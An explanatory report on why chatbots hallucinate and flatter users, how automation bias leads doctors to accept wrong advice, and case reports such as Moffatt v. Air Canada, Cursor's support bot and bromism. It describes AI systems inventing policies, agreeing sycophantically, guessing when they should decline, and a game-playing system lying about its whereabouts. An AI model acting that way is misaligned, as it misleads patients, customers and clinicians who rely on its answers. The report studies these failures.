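# Deceptive and hallucinating chatbots in everyday life, and the risk to patients when doctors trust wrong AI advice

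## Wrong answers, misleading behaviour and automation bias: the basic ideas

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about symptoms, medicines, legal trouble and loneliness, and doctors use the same kind of system to help with diagnosis and treatment or to draft notes. Many of the answers are good, but some are false, and the wording seldom shows which. Much therefore depends on whether the patient or doctor notices an error before acting on it, so research on the subject has to cover both what chatbots produce and how people use it.

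### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce likely continuations. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model generates an answer. The model processes all the tokens so far and computes a score for each possible next token. The software then picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

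The scores come from training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers first have the model process a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. Later they refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. Many current systems also generate intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer, or search the web and use what they find. These additions make errors rarer but do not eliminate them, and a search can introduce new ones. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

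The basic cycle has no step that checks a sentence against the facts. Grammar, tone and medical vocabulary are patterns in text, and a model can reproduce them equally well whether the fact it states is right or wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, an LLM sometimes answered "KRASG12 'C'", which is correct, and sometimes "KRASG12 'D'", which is wrong, although the instructions were identical. The answers differ by one letter, and a reader who does not already know the target cannot tell from the text which is correct.

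In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) show the same problem in a whole treatment plan. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how to manage cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The plan was detailed and orderly, but it advised starting HIV drugs within two weeks of the antifungal treatment, which a randomised trial had found increases deaths. They then asked the newer GPT-4 to check the plan, and it approved the plan as consistent with clinical guidelines. Both models are now long out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely since then, but that even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates.

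### Hallucination, misleading behaviour and lying

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Other definitions exist, and *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) describes some of them as contradictory. It also reports a useful distinction between factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable knowledge, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the model's source or instructions. Faithfulness matters most for summaries and for AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. A note that includes a cough the patient never mentioned is unfaithful, even if the cough is plausible.

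Other misleading behaviour comes from what training rewards. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user whether or not the user is right. If raters prefer agreeable answers, training makes agreement more likely. Some chatbots adopt a false identity or put emotional pressure on users to keep talking. Bengio and colleagues mention a game-playing system that excused a late reply by telling another player it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Manipulation is the general term for influence through flattery, guilt, false identity or pressure instead of reasons. Fact-checkers can miss it because praise for a bad plan may contain no false facts.

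Lying, in the ordinary sense, also requires a speaker who believes a statement is false and says it to make someone else believe it. It is hard to establish from an LLM's output whether it can meet that condition, and Shkolnikov uses a thought experiment to show why. A machine tosses one coin to decide whether it "will" or "will not" trade on insider information, and a second coin to decide whether it "will" or "will not" admit this to the user. One time in four, it announces that it will make the trade and conceal it. The transcript looks like fraud, but the machine did not choose concealment for its effect on anyone.

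Shkolnikov proposes testing for deception using the model's scores instead of its words. A model that has made a forbidden trade can protect its gain by denying the trade, whereas a model that hasn't made one gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favours false answers mainly when they benefit it, that is some evidence of a deceptive mechanism. In experiments on two families of openly available models, deceptive-looking behaviour sometimes appeared without the corresponding mechanism. Other interventions showed that the information available to the recipient can shift a model's preference towards a misleading answer. Even then, the strategy may have come from the training text or the prompt.

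Researchers disagree about whether "deception" requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the LLM itself considers false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) holds that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead, but notes that this is awkward to apply to language models, whose apparent beliefs change readily with the context. Park and colleagues, whose definition Shkolnikov discusses, instead count any systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals. *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception by function, and excludes hallucination because the system gains nothing from what the receiver does. Philosophers had long disagreed about the same question in humans. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive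 Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites some who count only intentional acts and others who also count leaving a person in a false belief by saying nothing.

Defining deception by its effect is more practical for studying patients and other users, because the experiments measure what people come to believe and do, and rarely examine the model's internal workings. Deception here therefore means behaviour that leads a user to a false belief, and the term does not imply that the chatbot has intentions. This broad definition also covers a hallucination that convinces somebody, so narrower terms are still needed where the cause of the error matters.

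The term "hallucination" also has critics. In psychiatry it means a perception without a stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that an LLM perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the production of false details by someone who does not recognise them as false. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text, but find "hallucination" a fair analogy for speech-recognition software that inserts words nobody spoke. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, object that the term stigmatises people who do hallucinate, and suggest "AI misinformation" instead.

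More radically, Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the chatbot's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. A liar has to care about the truth enough to steer someone away from it, but on their view ChatGPT's output involves no concern with either conveying the truth or hiding it. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* adds that "hallucination" suggests a normally working system has broken down, when it is operating as designed whether its answer is right or wrong. The argument describes next-token prediction well, but it fits less well with Shkolnikov's finding that a recipient's knowledge can alter a model's preference for a false answer.

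"Confabulation" would not settle the choice of term, because technical authors already use it in incompatible ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so the error may disappear when the same question is run again. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that persist whatever one changes at the time of use, typically because the training data lacked the information. That paper uses "semantic illusion" for the opposite case, in which the model has the information but the answer does not reflect it. The standard example is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people readily answer "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues give the same question as an example of confabulation. "Hallucination" is at least the word that most readers recognise, and it implies nothing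 here about perception.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in computerised cockpits and described two forms: errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

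In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

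The students did not behave this way because they overestimated the aid, since they put its reliability at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports similar behaviour by professionals in simulated flights. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, but afterwards stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

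The aided students nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without the aid. Following a machine's advice is often right, and an experiment that counts only how often people accept bad advice will make it seem best to distrust all of it. Some experiments therefore report two rates. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. The resistance rate is the share in which a person who was right kept their answer despite wrong advice from the AI.

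*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) gives a clinical example of each error. The prescribing software it studied was a form of clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. The 120 participants, all senior medical students, could open a drug reference at any point.

- Commission: the software raised a false alarm about a safe medicine, and students withheld the medicine in 64 per cent of scenarios, compared with 7 per cent when they had no alerts at all.
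- Omission: the software raised no alarm about a dangerous prescription, and students missed the danger in 78 per cent of scenarios, compared with 49 per cent without alerts.

When the alerts were correct, students missed only 8 per cent of the dangerous prescriptions. These alerts were pop-up warnings, whereas a chatbot offers whole arguments, but Schwartz and colleagues expect both errors to occur with chatbots too. A doctor might start HIV drugs too early because the chatbot's plan recommended it, or leave a catheter in a patient with a fungal bloodstream infection because the plan did not mention removing it.

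### From a false output to a harmed patient

A wrong answer injures a patient only if a person sees it, fails to catch the error and acts on it, and the action then makes the patient worse. The chance that an answer causes harm is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the chance of each later step. Suppose, with invented figures, that one answer in ten contains a serious error, and that a doctor reads every answer, misses half the errors and acts on 80 per cent of those missed. If a tenth of these actions cause injury, there will be four injuries per thousand answers (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004). Each later chance applies only to the errors that got through the previous step, which are likely to be the plausible ones.

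Good performance at one link does not carry over to the next by itself. In a trial reviewed by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76 per cent, and doctors who could not scored 74. Different links need different studies:

| Design | What it involves | Link it measures | What it leaves open |
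|---|---|---|---|
| Case report | A clinician or a court describes what happened to one person who relied on an AI answer. | The whole chain, once | How often this happens |
| Audit | Researchers put a set of questions to a chatbot and grade the answers. | Whether the model errs | Whether anyone would believe the answer |
| Vignette experiment | Participants judge short written patient cases (vignettes) with or without AI advice. | Whether people catch errors, and what they would decide | What they do with real patients |
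| Field trial | Researchers compare care with and without the tool in working clinics, preferably after assigning it at random. | What clinicians do and, in some trials, how patients fare | Which link failed, and rare harms |
| Survey | Researchers ask people which tools they use and how they treat the answers. | Who sees AI answers, and whether they report checking them | What they actually do |

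The pilots' questionnaire shows why surveys need to be read with caution, and vignette experiments need caution for a different reason. Many of them contain planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into the advice to see whether people notice. In one mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in systems in clinical use. Such a design measures how people respond to an error, but not how often they will encounter one. Field trials come closest to real patient care, but they are usually sized to detect benefit, so a trial that reports no harm may have been too small to find it.

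## Why chatbots state falsehoods with confidence, and why people accept them

The best-known explanation of why chatbots produce false answers comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season. Their explanation covers both stages of training, the initial processing of text and the later refinement.

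### Why training on text produces errors

In the first stage a model learns which statements are likely, given the text it has processed. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, sorting a pile of statements, half of them valid and half false, into the two kinds. Any language model can double as a sorter: take the probability it gives each statement, and accept the statement if that probability is above a cut-off. A model that seldom generated falsehoods would have to give them low probabilities, so it would also sort well. Producing valid text is therefore at least as hard as judging validity, and wherever sorting goes wrong, generation does too. Roughly:

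error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The full formula subtracts two corrections, both usually small. The first is the ratio of valid to false statements, which is tiny for a birthday because there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The second measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. First-stage training pushes a model towards calibration, because consistently overstating or understating probabilities makes its predictions of the text worse.

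A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the proof gives a minimum error rate that depends on what share of them appear exactly once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not account for user questions or "I don't know" replies.

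The proof assumes that every sentence in the training text is true. Real text contains errors, which models also reproduce, so actual error rates may be higher. Other mistakes happen because the model is weak, and a better model avoids them. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related model R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted them correctly. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training text, though a web search might.

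Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the seen-once prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. In very simple models that learn only which item follows which, trained on film facts, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent as the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent. They then trained small, older language models on invented biographies. In one, T5-small, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40 per cent. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition cut it by 8 to 10 per cent. The theory allows for such reductions because repetition makes a model overconfident about some facts, and the minimum hallucination rate it predicts is lower for a miscalibrated model. All these models are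 far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original version, a "fact" is whatever the source of the training text contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By this definition, a new and correct inference about a patient would count as an error.

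The floor also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But that proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know", even though the difference between a refusal and a false dose matters a great deal to a patient.

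### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers could use the second stage of training to reward a model for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, reward guessing instead. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 marks on average, more than admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer with some false details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that when another LLM marks the answers, it tends to favour longer ones and often accepts fluent errors as correct.

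Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) marks for a mistake. If a model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected mark for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

and this is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint prints 2, which does not match its own formula.) A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 marks from answering, and it does better to decline.

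| Chance of being right | Expected mark with no penalty | Expected mark with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −2.96 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Any, but the reply is "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The threshold can reflect what a mistake costs. For a drug dose one might want 0.99, which makes the penalty 99.

The scheme works only if the model can usefully estimate its own chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an incentive does not give it that ability. There is some evidence that models can make this estimate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a confidence score computed from GPT-4o's answer probabilities predicted both its errors and which questions it declined. With no stated threshold, the model was as likely to decline as to answer at a score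 of about 77 per cent.

Stating a threshold alone seems to do little, at least in smaller models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models. On a subset of 500, with the threshold at 0.75, the models declined to answer 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the figure by less than one percentage point. Larger models do respond to the threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of the Kalai paper, four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, yet at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than a system that never answers.

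Training can achieve what the prompt alone does not. An earlier attempt to vary the penalty during training had no effect on the model's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training method, which compares several answers to the same question and rescales their marks to a common spread. If a batch contains only right and wrong answers, the rescaled marks are the same whether a mistake loses one mark or nine. He and colleagues removed the rescaling and limited the largest penalties. As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions that their small model, built on Qwen3-4B, declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 per cent requested.

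It is harder to show that benchmarks lead the chatbots people use to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that companies tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing, and Kalai and colleagues show this incentive but do not measure its effect on any commercial model. The closest to a direct test is the work by He and colleagues, in which a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong marking hardly changed its behaviour when users asked for higher accuracy. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises the commercial objection that users who keep getting "I don't know" may go elsewhere. If so, companies have a reason to tolerate guessing whatever the benchmarks reward.

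Some benchmarks now penalise wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests factual recall, deducts marks for them. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The current leader in the Artificial Analysis rankings, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67 and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, as the meaning of zero implies, the model answers about 12 per cent of questions wrongly and declines about 9 per cent. Leading models have become much more knowledgeable, but on these figures Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses more often than it declines when it lacks the answer.

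### How training on approval produces sycophancy

The second stage also rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Raters cannot check every fact, so tone and agreement affect their choices. Suppose a user writes that she is sure an antibiotic will clear her cold. One answer explains that colds are viral and antibiotics do not help, while the other praises her for acting early. If raters choose the praise even 55 times in 100, training tends to make the model more agreeable, because it reinforces whatever raters prefer on average.

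*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several leading models. They traced it partly to the rating data, in which users tended to rate answers that matched their expectations above more accurate ones. The best-known case in a released product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Unlike a model that is guessing, a sycophantic model may have the right answer available. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes sycophancy as a model abandoning its own knowledge to agree with a user's false premise.

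Preference training may also reward a confident manner. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) reports an argument by DeVilling that this kind of training favours fluent assertion over having grounds for it. Moon's measurements fit that argument. In all four model families, preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. A simple rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the difference, so the training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. Kalai and colleagues reprint a similar result for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before this training and less so afterwards.

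Okumura's own experiment tested four models from 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each received business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. When the question was academic, the models avoided making a causal claim in 92 to 100 per cent of responses. When the user wanted practical advice about the same data, they avoided it in only 7 to 18 per cent. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caution in at least 71 per cent of cases for every model, so the models were evidently able to express the doubt they had left out. Okumura suspects that training for helpfulness is the cause, but the experiment did not vary the training and so could not test this. Patients mostly ask what they should do, and in the experiment requests of that kind got much less cautious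 answers.

### Why people accept the answer

The standard account of automation bias starts from limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as Okumura summarises them, reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, a general reliance on the machine, from automation bias, and explained both by how people divide their attention. People monitoring several things give less attention to the one that seems to be working without supervision, and they skip checks most often when their mental load is high. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of automated advice, mostly clinical decision support, and documented how often the bias occurs and what increases or reduces it.

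Medical work puts a heavy load on attention. According to Sánchez, working memory holds about four items, which limits how many diagnoses a doctor can weigh at once, and vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. The students in Skitka's flight simulator rated their aid as less reliable than it was but still followed its wrong instructions, which limited attention explains and trust does not. If attention is the problem, warning people that the machine makes mistakes may not help much.

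Checking also takes time, and the time spent per error found rises as the assistant becomes more accurate. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always exposes a mistake. A doctor would spend an average of one hour checking for each error found if the assistant is wrong once in 20 answers, and ten hours if it is wrong once in 200. Skipping the check can look reasonable for any single answer, and may be when the stakes are low, but the rare remaining errors can be just as dangerous.

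Chatbot answers are harder to check than pop-up alerts were because they contain more to check. Okumura argues that fluent explanations make an answer more believable, and that a chatbot's tone stays the same even though its reliability varies between subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy?* adds that people may treat a chatbot like a traditional reference work. It cites a study in which only 0.6 per cent of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when the questions concerned science with broad consensus. A doctor who tries a chatbot on common diseases will probably see it do well, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* reports more hallucination on rare conditions, where training text is scarce. Doctors are also least able to spot mistakes about these conditions from memory.

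Sánchez contrasts two ways of using such advice. In calibrated reliance, the doctor forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one more piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the doctor sees the output first, anchors on it and defers to the system when they disagree. He presents these as the ends of a scale, and nobody has shown that doctors fall into two distinct groups.

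### The arithmetic of reliance

Whether reliance helps depends on what happens when the doctor and the assistant disagree. If the two rates defined earlier are known, the accuracy of the pair is:

team accuracy = P(both right) + P(person wrong, AI right) × adoption rate + P(person right, AI wrong) × resistance rate

The formula assumes that a doctor keeps an answer when both are right, and that nobody finds the right answer when both are wrong. Take a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time, with both rates at 65 per cent. These are round figures for illustration; the experiments with doctors who consult a chatbot supply measured ones. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that the assistant is no more likely to fail on the cases that defeat the doctor. For 1,000 patients the result is:

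| | Assistant right 90% of the time | Assistant right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 480 |
| Doctor wrong, assistant right | 180, of which the doctor adopts 117 | 120, of which the doctor adopts 78 |
| Doctor right, assistant wrong | 80, of which the doctor keeps 52 | 320, of which the doctor keeps 208 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Right in the end | 889 | 766 |

The doctor would get 800 right alone. The better assistant therefore raises accuracy from 80 to 88.9 per cent, and the worse one lowers it to 76.6. An assistant with accuracy *q* leaves the doctor's accuracy unchanged if it corrects as many errors as it introduces. This happens when 0.2 × *q* × 0.65 = 0.8 × (1 − *q*) × 0.35, which gives a *q* of about 68 per cent.

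An assistant can thus help even if it is less accurate than the doctor, because the doctor in the example can partly tell good advice from bad. The doctor switches in 65 per cent of the cases where switching is right and in only 35 per cent of those where it is wrong. A doctor who switched equally often in both kinds of case would benefit only if the assistant were right more than 80 per cent of the time. However, 88.9 per cent is slightly below the better assistant's accuracy on its own.

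General scepticism is no remedy either, because the right amount depends on how good the assistant is on the cases at hand, which a doctor seldom knows. If a warning makes the doctor more stubborn, resistance might rise to 75 per cent and adoption fall to 55 per cent. The team's accuracy would then improve from 76.6 to 78.6 per cent with the 60 per cent assistant, but drop from 88.9 to 87.9 per cent with the 90 per cent assistant.

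The results get worse if the errors coincide. Suppose the assistant with 90 per cent accuracy fails only on patients whom the doctor also gets wrong. Both are then wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000 instead of 20, and the team's accuracy falls from 88.9 to 86.5 per cent. With the 60 per cent assistant and as much overlap as possible, the team's accuracy falls from 76.6 to 73 per cent. The accuracy the assistant needs to break even rises from 68 to 80 per cent, because it now has to be better than the doctor to help.

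Doctors and chatbots are likely to make some of the same mistakes, since rare diseases are hard for doctors to diagnose and thinly covered in the chatbots' training text. Sycophancy can add more shared mistakes. If a doctor types in a mistaken diagnosis and asks whether it fits, the chatbot may agree and give supporting reasons. The doctor then has no disagreement to prompt a second look and becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

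## Case reports and court records: wrong answers that people acted on

A case report describes one wrong answer and its consequences. The documented cases range from an overpaid airfare to a death, and the quality of their records varies widely. The airfare case involved the smallest loss but has the best record, because a tribunal had to rule on it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, which Moffatt saved as a screenshot, passengers could claim the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought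 two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into February. An employee eventually conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not pay.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Its decision, by Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, deals with three defences:

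- The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.
- The airline pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
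- The airline relied on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (His own itemised figures add up to C$670.88, so two slips in addition left Moffatt C$20 short.)

This unusually complete record includes the chatbot's exact words, the correct policy, dated emails and a finding on what would have happened without the wrong answer. Rivers accepted that, in that case, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Rivers based this on Moffatt's statement and on conduct consistent with it, and the tribunal only had to think it more likely than not.

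However, the record does not show what kind of chatbot it was. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it, and the conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT's release. The false rule may have come from a language model, or an employee may have typed it into a script, so the case is weaker evidence about LLMs than its fame suggests. The legal result would have been the same in both situations, because Rivers treated a chatbot and a static page alike. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools.

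### The Cursor support bot

The cause of an error at Anysphere, the company behind the programming assistant Cursor, is not in doubt. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that in April 2025, Cursor logged customers out when they switched between devices. Some who wrote to customer support received an email signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Cursor had no such rule, and "Sam" was an AI support bot.

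The company's cofounder Michael Truell admitted the error on two online forums, and Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces his statements. He wrote that customers were free to use several machines and that the company had refunded the developer who raised the matter. It had also begun to label AI-written support emails. The logouts apparently came from a software fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

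The invented policy was easy to believe because it explained something customers could see for themselves. It was also hard to check. Moffatt could have followed a link to the correct rule, but a Cursor customer who doubted the policy would naturally have asked customer support, which had given the false answer.

The consequences are much less certain than the error. Goldman mentions reports of cancelled subscriptions but gives no number. The customer's Reddit post quoting the email has since disappeared. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, draws on three press reports and also describes the cancellations only as "reportedly" caused by the bot. It lists the developer of the underlying model as unknown.

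### Sodium bromide in place of salt

In the best-known medical case, the patient was clearly injured, but the chatbot's role is open to doubt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he reported taking no medicines or supplements.

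His physical examination was normal, but his blood chloride measured 126 mmol/L, against a normal range of 98 to 108. His "anion gap", which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. The gap is normally positive because blood contains other negatively charged substances that the formula leaves out. A strongly negative gap suggests that a measurement is wrong, and here it was the chloride. The hospital's test gives a falsely high chloride reading when the blood contains a lot of bromide, which is chemically similar. The doctors doubted the reading, consulted poison control and concluded that he probably had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was a familiar cause of psychiatric illness when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

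During his first day in hospital, the man became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They treated him with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic. He recovered over three weeks, stopped the antipsychotic before going home and was still well two weeks later. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range.

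As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. According to the case report, the substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

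The doctors never had his chat log, and they write that they will never know for certain what answer he received. They infer from the timing that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters. It contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would have asked.

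This test makes the man's account plausible, but it used the doctors' wording and a single model. It also suggests that the chatbot may not have stated anything false, since bromide does replace chloride in some chemical uses. If so, the chatbot's mistake was not asking what the substitute was for, and a fact-checker might have passed the answer. The man had also planned the experiment himself, and by his account the chatbot contributed only the choice of chemical. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a request for comment by pointing to the company's terms, which say the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

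### False diagnoses in a London patient's record

An AI answer can harm a patient who never consulted a chatbot. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his notes with him.

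The diagnosis came from a summary marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a tool from Anima Health, drafts summaries of the documents that doctors' practices receive. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about the date of the entry, but the summary did not mention this. Instead it recorded chest pain, breathlessness, probable angina due to coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City". These look like placeholders, so the tool may have filled in a template instead of misreading a real letter. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions.

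A person is supposed to check every such summary. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error".

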